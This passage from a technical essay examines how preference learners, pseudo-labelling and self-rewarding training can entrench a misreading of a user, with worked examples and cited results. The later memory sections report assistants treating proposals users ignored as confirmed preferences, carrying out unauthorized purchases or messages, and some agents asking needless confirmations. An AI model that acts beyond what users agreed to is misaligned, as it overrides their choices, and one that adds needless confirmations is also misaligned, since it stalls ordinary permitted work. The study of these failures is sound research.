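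Jin and colleagues proved that such bad solutions persist even with unlimited data and groups that are equal in size, well separated and known to be Gaussian, and that their likelihood can be arbitrarily far below the best. Researchers had hoped that unlimited data would eliminate these solutions, at least in this case.

Random starts do not reliably avoid them either. A common method picks M data points at random as the starting centres for M groups. Jin and colleagues constructed cases, with the groups nested in pairs of pairs, in which this method fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−cM), where c is a positive constant. Counting the starts that could succeed in their construction gives each random start at most an 8% chance of success with eight groups and about 0.1% with sixteen. Twenty random starts would then have up to an 80% chance of including a good one with eight groups, but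 only about 2% with sixteen. These are worst cases, and real groups of users are unlikely to be nested so neatly, but they show that adding a few more random starts can quite suddenly stop working as the number of groups grows.

A reasonable start solves the problem if the groups are far enough apart. Zhao, Li and Sun (2018), in *Statistical Convergence of the EM Algorithm on Gaussian Mixture Models*, proved that EM converges to the truth if every starting centre lies within a certain distance of its group's true centre. For widely separated groups, this distance is nearly half the gap between the two closest groups. In a simulation with five groups, they started each centre at 40% of that gap from its true position, and the estimates settled after about four rounds. A builder could probably get that close with a handful of labelled users of each type, if somebody knows what the types are.

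### How good the first labels have to be

Self-training with yes-or-no labels has a similar requirement, which Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, express as a maximum initial error. If the first classifier makes fewer errors than a certain constant, repeated self-training on unlabelled data brings it as close as desired to the best possible classifier. The theorem assumes that:

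- the data form two equally common classes, centred on opposite points μ and −μ;
- within each class, the data scatter equally in all directions and thin out steadily with distance from the centre, without extreme outliers or very dense or empty spots near the middle;
- the classifier is linear, so it adds up weighted features and labels each case by the sign of the total;
- the learner uses a fresh batch of unlabelled data in each round, and rescales its weights to a fixed length after each step.

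To get within ε of the lowest possible error, the learner needs roughly d/ε² unlabelled examples, where d is the number of features. If the classes are far enough apart, the number of human labels it needs to start is proportional to d and does not depend on ε, so halving ε takes four times as much unlabelled data but no more human labels. This is the strongest theoretical argument for bootstrapping a value learner.

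The threshold in the theorem is very strict. The constant is R²/(72·C·U′), where R and U′ describe how densely the data fill the middle of each class and C depends on the training loss. For Gaussian classes and the common logistic loss, it is at most 0.08%, so the first classifier would have to mislabel fewer than one case in a thousand, which is possible only if the classes hardly overlap. In the reading-time example, even the best classifier mislabels 16% of cases, far too many for the theorem to apply, yet EM succeeds from any positive start. Constants in proofs are often much stricter than practice requires. A builder can conclude that a good enough start leads to a good result under these assumptions, but should find the actual threshold by simulation.

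A classifier that starts out better than chance may also improve with self-training but level off below the best possible accuracy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) derives a formula for how much each round improves a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes. In one of its examples, with 400 features and only 20 labelled cases, the formula gives an accuracy of 65% for the initial classifier and 91% for the best possible one. If each round uses 400 new unlabelled cases, accuracy rises to 72%, 79% and 83% over the first three rounds, then levels off at about 85%. With fewer than about 110 new cases, the first round makes the classifier worse than it was with the 20 labels alone.

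So a builder has to consider seed quality together with the amount of unlabelled data per round. The case with little data matters most for personal assistants, because one user produces far less data than a population does.

### When every start gives the same answer

In some learners the structure of the data overrides the seeds. Computational linguists met this problem in programs that grow lists of related words. Such a program takes a few seed words, finds phrases in which they occur, adds other words that occur in the same phrases, and repeats. The lists tend to fill up with common words that have little to do with the seeds, which linguists call semantic drift. In 2008, Mamoru Komachi and colleagues showed that in a simplified version of one such program, Espresso, the ranking of words no longer depends on the seeds after enough rounds.

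This happens because each round multiplies the scores by the same table of connections. Suppose an assistant looks for signs of satisfaction and starts from either follow-up questions or silences. In each round, the new score for follow-up questions is 1 times their old score plus 0.5 times the old score for silences. The new score for silences is 2 times their old score plus 0.5 times the old score for follow-up questions. Silences have the larger multiplier because there are more of them and they resemble one another.

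| Round | Share of follow-up questions, seeded with follow-up questions | Share of follow-up questions, seeded with silences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 45% | 26% |
| 3 | 36% | 28% |
| Limit | 29% | 29% |

The limit is the leading eigenvector of the table, the mix of scores that dominates after repeated multiplication. It depends only on how the events are connected. Oymak and Gulcu find a related effect in self-training, where a classifier trained with regularization, a standard penalty on large weights, tends to follow the directions in which the data vary most. This helps if people's wants account for most of the variation, but in a log of user behaviour the largest variation may come from the time of day or the type of task.

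A learner can also reach the same wrong answer from every start because its model cannot express the right one. Suppose a user wants 50 words for an email and 650 for a report, and writes two emails for every report. An assistant that assumes one preferred length and fits it by least squares will arrive at 250 words whatever its first guess was. The likelihood has a single peak, so Wu's theorem guarantees that EM would find it from any seed. To fix the error, the model must let the preferred length depend on the task.

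Agreement between runs is therefore limited evidence. It shows that the starting point did not decide the outcome, but runs that share a false assumption also agree.

### Starting from an assumption about people

The two mirror-image solutions of the reading-time example have a close counterpart in the study of human values. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a reversed account of what people want fits their behaviour just as well comes down to two lines of algebra. They describe a person by a reward function R, which states what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour with all the person's skill and bias. The observed behaviour is p(R). Now define a reversed planner, −p, that responds to any wants as p would respond to their opposite:

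(−p)(R) = p(−R)

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who wants −R and pursues it with the planner −p thus behaves exactly like the original person. The original person is fairly good at getting what they want, while the second is equally good at getting the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever policy a learner follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

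In the reading-time example, five labels were enough to choose between the two solutions. Labels help less here because giving a label is also behaviour. A user who rates detailed answers highly may like detail and rate sincerely, or dislike it and rate perversely. Almost everyone would rightly accept the first explanation, but they would base that on a general belief about people, not on the ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions, and the starting point is one place to put them.

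Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of starting point in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated people moving around small grids with rewarding and harmful squares. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, or too confident or too cautious about slipping. Half of the simulated people also chose somewhat at random. A neural network had to learn both how a person planned and what they wanted from 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, the researchers first trained the network's planning part to imitate a perfect planner, then let it adapt to the person. In the other, they skipped that first step. They scored the inferred wants by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing them.

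| | Reward earned, with near-optimal start | Reward earned, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning planner and wants together | 86% | 3% |
| Learning them in alternation | 85% | −4% |

The version without the start still predicted behaviour better when it learned both parts together. On new grids, it predicted the actions of perfect planners 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with the start, and it also did better for every other type of person. But it had learned almost nothing about what people wanted, so a builder who judges a value learner by how well it predicts clicks or edits would have picked the wrong version.

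Assuming perfect planning only at the start also worked better than assuming it throughout. For people who usually chose good actions but with some randomness, a learner that always assumed perfect planning earned 8.5% of the possible reward, while one that started from that assumption and then adapted earned about 90%. The starting assumption set the direction of learning, but the learner could still correct the details later.

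The experiment used simulated people in small grids, and nearly all of them were competent enough for the assumption to be roughly true. The assumption is less safe for the man who scrolls until one every morning. Shah and colleagues also tried giving the learner the person's wants for 7,000 tasks and having it infer them only in the remaining 1,000. That earned 90% without assuming competence. With real people, someone has to supply the known wants, so this method depends on outside evidence.

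### Annotators who share a misreading

Builders often collect seed labels from several people and use EM to combine them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the method for medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. The E-step estimates the true label of each case from the votes, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. The M-step re-estimates each observer's reliability by comparing their votes with the estimated labels. If errors are independent, the method can identify careless annotators without an answer key and do better than a majority vote.

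It fails if annotators make the same mistake. Suppose five people compare pairs of answers. Three of them always choose the longer answer, perhaps because the instructions led them to equate length with effort. The other two read carefully and choose the better answer 90% of the time. The longer answer is better in half of the pairs.

The usual starting point is a majority vote, which the three win every time, so the M-step rates them as 100% accurate. The careful readers agree with them on half of the pairs, so it rates the careful readers as 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. The next E-step gives the careful readers no weight, and the estimates stop changing. The model is then completely certain of its final labels, although only half are correct, and a manager who relied on its reliability scores would dismiss the careful readers.

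Adding annotators who received the same instructions would not help, and neither would adding copies of one language model, because the copies are likely to share its biases. The extreme case is a language model that grades its own answers. The later discussion of whether self-training finds the truth covers this case.

### Choosing a start in practice

The simplest precaution is to train the model from several starting points. This helps when solutions differ in how well they fit, as with Jin and colleagues' merged groups, because the builder can keep the run with the highest likelihood. It can't help the builder choose between mirror-image readings, which fit equally well, or detect a model that is wrong from every start. Comparing the runs can also serve as a diagnostic, which a later section covers.

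A second option is to calculate a start from simple statistics of the data, such as averages and rates of agreement. Statisticians call these statistics moments. Suppose three annotators label the same cases as good or bad, with independent errors, and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Let c be the margin by which an annotator is right more often than wrong, so the three have margins of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Two annotators agree more often than they disagree by a margin equal to the product of their own margins. The builder can observe these three products, which are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, without knowing any true label. The first annotator's margin then follows:

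c₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ = +0.8 or −0.8

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, extend this idea to many annotators and more than two labels. They divide the annotators into three groups, estimate rough error rates from the groups' joint voting patterns, and start the Dawid–Skene method from those estimates. Ordinary EM can get trapped in a poor solution, but with this start, and under some conditions on the data, one round of EM is enough to get close to the theoretical limit on accuracy.

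Moments do not determine what the labels mean. In the example above, the agreement rates would be the same if all three annotators were wrong as often as they are right, which is why c₁ has two possible signs. Zhang and colleagues resolve this by assuming that each group, on average, gives the correct label more often than any particular wrong one. They also assume that annotators' errors are independent. The three annotators who always choose the longer answer violate that assumption, and because they agree perfectly, the calculation would rate them as perfectly accurate.

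The variety of the seed labels can matter more than their number. Suppose that one week in ten is unusual enough to reverse what the user's behaviour normally means, and that each label is otherwise right 84% of the time. Five labels from a single week then give the right direction 88% of the time, compared with 92% for five labels from five separate weeks. Twenty-five labels from one week give the right direction at most 90% of the time, because an unusual week makes the whole batch misleading, while 25 labels from 25 different weeks do so more than 99% of the time.

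Seeds should also vary in whatever might be confused with the preference. Frei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when data contain a misleading feature alongside the real one, self-training learns to ignore the misleading feature, provided that the initial classifier does not depend on it much. For the busy-week assistant, the misleading feature is hurry. If every seed is a short email from a hurried user, the first model cannot distinguish the effects of hurry from the user's taste. A few emails from a quiet afternoon, or one long report written with care, would help more than another fifty emails from the same week.

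## Deciding which inferred preferences may count as evidence

Even a learner with accurate and varied seed labels soon has far more labels of its own than labels from people. It can accept every label as a definite yes or no, accept every label with its probability, accept only labels above a confidence threshold, or accept only labels on which repeated judgments agree. The last three options limit the damage from random mistakes, but they can't detect a misreading because they rely on the same model that misread the person.

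When an assistant keeps notes on its user, its builder must also decide whether each note may count as evidence. The builder can add a check for whether the user ever agreed with the note, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

### Yes-or-no labels and probabilities

A hard label records the more probable answer as if it were certain, while a soft label records the probability. The difference matters most when real evidence is rare. Suppose the busy-week assistant is 88% confident that its user prefers short answers. It gives 100 short answers, and the user complains about one and says nothing about the other 99. The assistant labels the 99 silent cases itself, records the complaint as a zero, and fits one probability to all 100 cases. The best-fitting probability is the average of the labels.

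With hard labels that average is 99%, so the assistant becomes more confident even though the user's only comment contradicted it. With soft labels the average is (99 × 0.88 + 0)/100, or 87%, so the complaint slightly lowers the assistant's confidence, as it should. If the assistant keeps relabelling the same cases and retraining on them, the hard-label version stays at 99% indefinitely, while the soft-label version's confidence shrinks by a hundredth of its current value each round and falls below 50% after 57 rounds. Soft labels don't strengthen a belief, because training a model that already predicts 88% on a label of 88% leaves its prediction unchanged. They still slow correction, and a steady supply of new silences would slow it further.

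The classic statement of this problem comes from an image recognition paper by Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. It defines confirmation bias as a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, which increases the network's confidence in its incorrect predictions and then tends to make them resistant to change. The team trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, with human labels for only 500 photographs. With plain pseudo-labelling, the networks misclassified 52% of the validation images, even though the team used soft labels, which it had found to work better than hard ones.

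Two changes greatly reduced the error. One was mixup, which blends pairs of images along with their labels, so that a picture might count as 70% cat and 30% dog. This discourages extreme confidence. The other was to put at least 16 human-labelled images in every training batch of 100, where random sampling would have included about one. Mixup alone reduced the error to 32%, the extra labelled images alone to 35%, and both together to 14%. With 4,000 human labels, the two changes helped less, reducing the error from 11.4% to 6.9%.

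Repeating real labels worked here because the labels were correct. If every batch for the busy-week assistant included 16 hurried emails, the assistant would train on the same misleading evidence more often. A later section covers how much a learner needs real labels as anchors.

### What a confidence threshold lets through

Suppose an assistant has labelled 1,000 cases. In 900 ordinary cases it makes scattered mistakes, and it is usually unsure when it does. In the other 100, the user wants detail, but the assistant is confident that they want brevity. The builder then adds a confidence threshold.

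| | Ordinary cases | Misread cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels before filtering | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels before filtering | 135 | 100 | 235 |
| Labels that pass the filter | 600 | 95 | 695 |
| Wrong labels that pass | 12 | 95 | 107 |

The filter lowers the error rate, the usual measure of success, from 23.5% to 15.4% overall and from 15% to 2% among ordinary cases. But the misreading's share of all errors rises from 43% to 89%, and misread cases now make up 14% of the training data instead of 10%. Nearly all the remaining errors point in the same direction, so they will not cancel out when the assistant retrains.

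This happens because confidence reflects how strongly a case matches the patterns a model has learned. Random mistakes tend to occur where no pattern fits well, so a threshold removes them. A misreading is a well-learned pattern, and the cases that fit it best get the highest confidence. A stricter threshold could therefore increase the share of misread cases. If it removed another 200 ordinary cases and only five misread ones, misread cases would make up more than 18% of the remaining data.

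### Accepting labels for one user

A threshold also needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry formula does not provide. Suppose a model scores two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the better responses from the worse ones. A threshold of 50 would accept both responses to the first prompt and reject both responses to the second. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this problem because they compare only responses to the same prompt.

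PerSPL, the method that Xu and colleagues developed for learning individual users' preferences, deals with this in four steps:

1. Centring. The model first trains on each user's real comparisons, with a small penalty of ((r⁺ + r⁻)/2)² for every pair, where r⁺ is the score of the preferred response and r⁻ is the score of the other. The penalty pulls the average of each pair towards zero. Full centring would turn both pairs in the example into 0.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off of 0 would then sort all four responses correctly.
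2. Calibration. For each user, the method fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that a response with that score was the one the user preferred. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall. It uses only the user's real comparisons, so the same response can count as good for one user and bad for another.
3. Thresholding. The method labels a response as liked if its probability exceeds a threshold, and as disliked if its probability is below one minus the threshold. It leaves out everything in between. The main experiments used thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.
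4. Starting again. The method resets the trainable part of the reward model to random values, trains it on the real comparisons and the accepted labels, and then replaces every pseudo-label with a new one.

Centring, the correction described earlier, turned a loss of 2.9 to 6.5 points for regular users into a gain of 0.5 to 1.8. It made almost no difference when the model trained only on real labels, so it helps by making the pseudo-labels usable. Users who joined later gained less, between 0 and 0.6 points.

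The threshold contributed surprisingly little. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5, which accepts nearly every response, reduced overall accuracy by only 0.19 points. But the kind of errors that remain could change even when overall accuracy barely does. Xu and colleagues warn that filtering can favour easy cases, and they advise builders to check the accuracy of accepted labels separately for each subgroup, which they have not yet done themselves. In the 1,000-case example, this check would show that 98% of the accepted labels are right in ordinary cases and none are right in misread ones.

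PerSPL has two good defences against its own mistakes. Pseudo-labels never enter the calibration, and a new model does not start from weights shaped by bad labels. However, the calibration uses the same comparisons the model trained on, so the scores may look more reliable than they would on fresh cases. A builder with enough labels could keep some out of training and use them for calibration.

A more serious gap is that the real labels may be misleading. If a user made all of their comparisons during a busy week, the calibration will be accurate for busy weeks, and every new model trained on those labels will learn the same misreading. PerSPL was 5.1 points ahead of its strongest rival when 40% of the labels were wrong, but the noise tests do not address this problem because they flipped labels at random instead of introducing a consistent misreading. A better test would reverse all of a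 user's comparisons on one subject, such as length, and measure how often the method still learns the true preference.

### Agreement across runs and rounds

Some builders look for agreement between repeated judgments. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used three batches of half a million unlabelled examples to train a reward model that explains its verdicts. They ran the model several times on each example, took the majority verdict as the label, and discarded labels with low confidence. A separate model then wrote a rationale for each verdict, and simple rules removed rationales that were too long, malformed or irrelevant.

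Repeated runs of one model have the same weakness as annotators who share a misreading. If a bias makes each run wrong 80% of the time on some type of case, a majority vote of five runs is wrong 94% of the time. The written rationales are not independent evidence either, because the model that writes them is given the verdict first and has to justify it. It could justify a wrong verdict just as fluently, and rules about length and format would not reveal the error.

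*ConsistRM* looks for agreement over time as well. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, have a model judge each pair of responses eight times, with +1 for a vote for one response and −1 for a vote for the other. The new label is the sign of

(average of the eight current votes) + (average of all earlier labels for this pair)

If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label in that round. Otherwise, training rewards verdicts that match the label and penalises those that don't.

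An eight-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 73.5% across five standard benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for the same model trained on human labels and 71.7% with majority voting alone. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. Removing the earlier labels from the formula lowered the score by 3.2 points, more than removing any other part. The team still used human labels to drop examples that the model already judged correctly all eight times.

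The same formula makes an early label very hard to overturn. Suppose every earlier label for a pair is +1, so their average is +1. If the model now votes seven to one the other way, the current votes average −0.75, the two averages sum to +0.25, and the label stays +1. Repeating that vote never changes the label, and each round of training pushes the model back towards +1. Even a unanimous contrary vote only brings the sum to zero, so the pair gets no label that round, and reversing the label takes another strong contrary vote. A single early label is enough to cause this, because the average of one +1 is also +1.

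Liang and colleagues trained for only four passes through the data, and most of the early labels were right, so keeping labels stable helped more than being able to revise them. They also retrained without the labels that contradicted human judgment, about 9.5% of the data late in training. The average benchmark score barely changed, from 73.5% to 73.3%, so those errors evidently did little harm to it. But an average over many varied questions cannot show whether the errors cluster around one kind of preference, which is what matters to a user the model has misread. If a learner might have started from a misreading, it is probably better to replace its old labels every round, as PerSPL does, even if the labels then fluctuate more.

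### Notes that nobody agreed to

Even a personal assistant that never retrains accepts evidence whenever it saves a note for later use. Many of these notes concern its own suggestions. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants can distinguish a suggestion the user accepted from one the user ignored. They call this ability grounding awareness, after "grounding", the linguistic term for how people in a conversation establish what they both accept.

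In one of their cases, an assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by the author instead of ones read by a celebrity. The user replied, "When does my passport expire?" LangMem, a widely available memory system, then stored a note that the user prefers author-narrated audiobooks, and added a false example of the user choosing a memoir. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models in the test followed the supposed preference without checking. One of them explained that it was acting on the user's preference for author narration.

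The full benchmark has 160 scenarios about preferences, delegated tasks and conventions, each with five versions, for a total of 800 test instances. In four versions, the user responds to the assistant's proposal by accepting it, accepting it only in certain situations, ignoring it, or accepting it and later changing it. The assistant never makes the proposal in the fifth version. The later request is the same in all five versions. The conversations are synthetic and run over 18 sessions across several months.

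Chen and colleagues score matched pairs of cases so that an assistant can't look competent by always acting or always asking. An assistant gets credit for recognising acceptance only if it acts when the user accepted the proposal and asks when the user ignored it. It gets credit for respecting scope only if it acts in the situation the user specified and asks in a different one. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across four models, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

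| What the assistant could draw on | Pairs right on acceptance | Pairs right on scope |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0–10% | 2–10% |
| Full conversation history | 3–14% | 5–43% |
| Mem0 | 3–13% | 3–23% |
| A-Mem | 0–10% | 0–15% |
| MemOS | 3–23% | 13–38% |
| LangMem | 6–23% | 12–32% |

These memory systems' failures go beyond a general weakness at remembering. With the same Alibaba model, MemOS scored 75% on a standard test of keeping facts up to date but 11% on recognising acceptance. The systems also fail at different stages. LangMem most often lost the user's response when it wrote the note. A-Mem usually stored the conversation but failed to find the response later, because a brief "yes" shares no words with a request about scarves or invitations. With the full history in view, an independent check could recover the user's response from the text in 71% of the errors.

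Adding detail to an assistant's notes can make it more likely to act on proposals the user ignored. When Mem0's notes included the content of the assistant's proposals, the Alibaba model carried out 53% of the proposals that users had ignored, up from 26%. When the notes also included whether the user had accepted each proposal, the figure fell to 29%. Better reasoning does not make up for the missing information. With reasoning switched on, the DeepSeek model got 7% of the acceptance pairs right when given only the proposals, and 73% when also given the users' responses.

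Complete personal agents have the same problem. Chen and colleagues examined the notes of two, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that had been ignored appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user. A later version of the assistant that read such a note would have no reason to doubt it.

### Checking what the user accepted

Chen and colleagues also built a remedy, the Grounding Layer, which works with existing models and memory systems and requires no training. It has three parts:

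- A ledger. After each session, a model updates a list of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, what it was, how the user responded, where it applies, what it replaced, and which part of the conversation supports it. The assistant's own proposals stay pending until the user accepts them.
- A gate. Before the agent does something with consequences, such as buying an item or sending a message, it looks for a relevant entry in the ledger. Fixed rules then allow the action, require the agent to ask first, or limit the action to the situation the user agreed to.
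- A provenance check. If the gate allows the action, the layer searches the original conversation for related exchanges, in case the ledger missed a proposal or a later change.

The Grounding Layer improved recognition of acceptance in all ten combinations of model and memory tested. The DeepSeek model with the full conversation history rose from 6% of pairs to 56%, and the Alibaba model with LangMem rose from 21% to 51%. Unauthorized actions, in which the assistant carries out a proposal that the user had ignored or had limited to other situations, fell from 44% to 8% for the Alibaba model with LangMem. Across all 800 instances, the assistants responded appropriately 81% to 85% of the time with the layer, compared with 55% to 70% without it.

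The checks may matter more than the ledger. One comparison using MemOS removed the ledger but kept the same rules and access to the original conversation. The full layer was clearly better for the DeepSeek model, which got 44% of acceptance pairs right with it and 27% without the ledger. For the Alibaba model, the difference could be due to chance. The ledger is itself an interpretation, because a language model writes it and can record silence as agreement. Access to the original words provides some protection. Removing the provenance check lowered accuracy by eight points for the Alibaba model and one point for the DeepSeek model.

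The layer would not help the user from the busy week, because it checks actions such as purchases and messages, and shortening answers would not trigger a check. Preferences about style and content have to be tested earlier, when the assistant writes the note or accepts the label.

### True preferences in the wrong place

A person's real preference can be poor evidence in a particular case. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how stored beliefs and preferences affect answers that should not depend on them. On factual questions, the memory systems tested lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 74% to between 56% and 63%. In three of the systems, running on a smaller model, more than 60% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory.

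General instructions to be careful did not solve the problem. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points. A reminder to use memory only when appropriate sometimes helped when a memory conflicted with the facts, but it reduced accuracy by 13 to 21 points on requests where the assistant should have used stored information about the user. The assistant needs information about which memories apply, which a general warning does not provide.

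*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied preferences about how an agent helps, such as how much it explains and when it acts without asking. Agents worked with four simulated users over 99 sessions each, and the users revealed their preferences only through their reactions. An agent without memory chose the right setting 50% of the time, and three systems that search stored memories did no better. An agent that kept a plain file of notes reached 59%. But when a user wanted different things at work and at home, this agent carried a preference from one context into the other in 27% of cases. For example, during a personal session, one user asked for one task at a time. The agent recorded this as a general rule and then usually followed it at work, where the user wanted something else.

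### A record that keeps the evidence

These failures suggest what an assistant should store. The event log that an earlier section recommended for diagnosis already holds the raw evidence. A record of an inferred preference should link to the relevant entries and add three pieces of information:

- Source: whether the idea came from the user, from the assistant, or from the assistant's reading of the user's behaviour.
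- Response: what the user did when the assistant put the preference to them, including nothing at all.
- Scope: the tasks, people and period that the evidence covers.

As in the log, the interpretation has a field of its own. Here is how the format would handle two earlier examples:

| Field | Audiobook | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The assistant's suggestion | The assistant's reading of the user's emails |
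| Raw evidence | The suggestion, followed by a question about a passport | The emails themselves, all from one week |
| Response | None | The assistant has not asked |
| Scope | One purchase | Emails written that week |
| Interpretation | May prefer author narration | May prefer brief answers |
| Status | Pending | Pending |

A pending record can help the assistant choose its next answer, but it should not enter the training data or appear in a later prompt as a fact about the user. It becomes evidence of a standing preference only if the user states the preference or accepts it. Identifiers that link each record to its derived labels make it possible to delete those labels if the record turns out to be wrong.

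People rarely accept an assistant's proposals explicitly. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals by assistants in a public collection of real conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% without conditions and another 2% with limits. In 41% of cases the user went along with the proposal, for example by asking for the next step, and in 24% they did not respond to it. Requiring explicit agreement would therefore discard most of the available evidence, but treating going along as agreement would turn many one-time decisions into permanent preferences. In a follow-up experiment, the notes LangMem retained described the proposal as a general preference 79% of the time when the user had gone along with it, and 77% of the time when the user had ignored it.

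A reasonable compromise is to treat each response as evidence only of what it shows. If a user goes along with a short summary, that supports a short summary for that task on that occasion. If the same user goes along with short summaries for several different tasks, in both busy and quiet weeks, the assistant has reason to ask whether they would like this to be the default. Answering one question at that point takes the user little effort. Asking every time would be tiresome, and some agents already come close to that. With the DeepSeek model, Hermes asked for unnecessary confirmation in 68% of the cases where the user had already agreed, and OpenJarvis did so in 89%. If the assistant records the user's answer and its scope, it can stop asking about what they have settled.

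## Testing whether self-training finds the truth or only grows more certain

Asking the user takes effort, and some learners never do it. In one such setup, a language model answers prompts, scores its own answers and trains on the scores, so every label it learns from is a pseudo-label. One proof from 2026 shows that the starting point's influence on how certain the model becomes fades exponentially. Another from the same year shows that training converges on whichever answer most of the model's first attempts gave. The two results are compatible, and the first does not show that a learner would recover from an early misreading.

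### A proof that a weak start stops mattering

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a model that rewards each answer according to how likely the model was to give it. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the reward is

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Each round runs without any human involvement. The model gives two answers to each of n prompts and compares their rewards. It is then trained to earn more reward on average, with a penalty for moving away from the old model.

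With a penalty weight of 1 and unlimited data, the best new model squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose an assistant would summarise a report in two lines 40% of the time, in a paragraph 35% of the time and in a full page 25% of the time. Over five rounds, the share of two-line summaries rises from 40% to 46%, 58%, 73%, 89% and then 99%, while the ranking of the three options stays the same. This kind of training is called sharpening, because it moves probability toward the answers that were already most probable, whether or not they are right.

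Fu and colleagues measure how undecided a model is by its condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1/π(y* | x)

Here y* is the model's most likely answer to the prompt. A model that gives this answer half the time has a condition number of 2, and one that always gives it has a condition number of 1. Long answers can make the number very large. If the most likely next word has a probability of 90% at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, and the condition number is about 38,000. A single round of training cannot reliably fix such a model. In the hardest cases, the new model still gives its most likely answer at most half the time on a share of prompts that is at least of the order of √(κ₀/n), where κ₀ is the condition number before training.

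Repeated rounds do better. After T rounds, the main theorem gives

P[π(y* | x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ 1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. On the right, c is the lowest probability of a favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite answer and the runner-up. The ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Only the last term contains κ₀, and that term shrinks with every round. With 10,000 prompts per round and c = 0.01, each round divides it by about 3.3, so ten more rounds divide it by about 160,000.

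The favourite answer in this formula is the final model's own, and no term in the formula refers to a person. Suppose two assistants serve the same user, and one starts out 60% in favour of short answers while the other starts out 60% in favour of long ones. If they have the same condition number, c and γ, the theorem's guarantee is the same for both. Each will become nearly certain, although at most one can be right about what the user prefers.

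Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external true preference. But they describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. The bound shows only that an indecisive start stops mattering. A model that starts out decisive but wrong has a condition number close to 1, which is excellent by this measure.

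Even the effect of the initial model's indecision fades less completely than the formula suggests, because the constant c covers the initial model as well as the later ones. This means κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, so the term that fades is never larger than the permanent term beside it. An initial model that is very unsure about some prompts therefore permanently weakens the guarantee.

### A proof that the first majority wins

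*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that rewards itself by majority vote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program can normally check each answer. The unsupervised version has no answer key, so this model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn nothing. When the model trains on the same questions it has to answer, this method is also called test-time reinforcement learning.

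Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the current model. The best possible update multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and rescales:

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, this becomes

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

The log-odds of the majority answer therefore rise by 1/β in every round. Suppose the answer is a misreading, such as "this user prefers short answers", and the model gives it 55% of the time. With β = 1, its probability reaches 77% after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. To justify the same increase, a Bayesian learner would need a new observation in each round that was 2.7 times as likely under the misreading as under its rival, but the model has observed nothing new. Real training steps go only part of the way to the optimal update, so the probability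 still rises, but more slowly.

The theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same in every round and that each update raises its probability. Under these assumptions, the model converges to giving the initial majority answer every time. With β = 1, the total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by 63% per round.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which is safe only when the lead is clear or there are many votes. If the misreading has a probability of 55% and its only rival 45%, the rival wins 38% of the time with nine votes and 16% of the time even with 99. An update in the rival's favour would raise it from 45% to 69%, making it the favourite. In a close contest, chance in the first few votes can therefore decide what the model ends up believing, much as the first signal does for Rabin and Schrag's biased reader.

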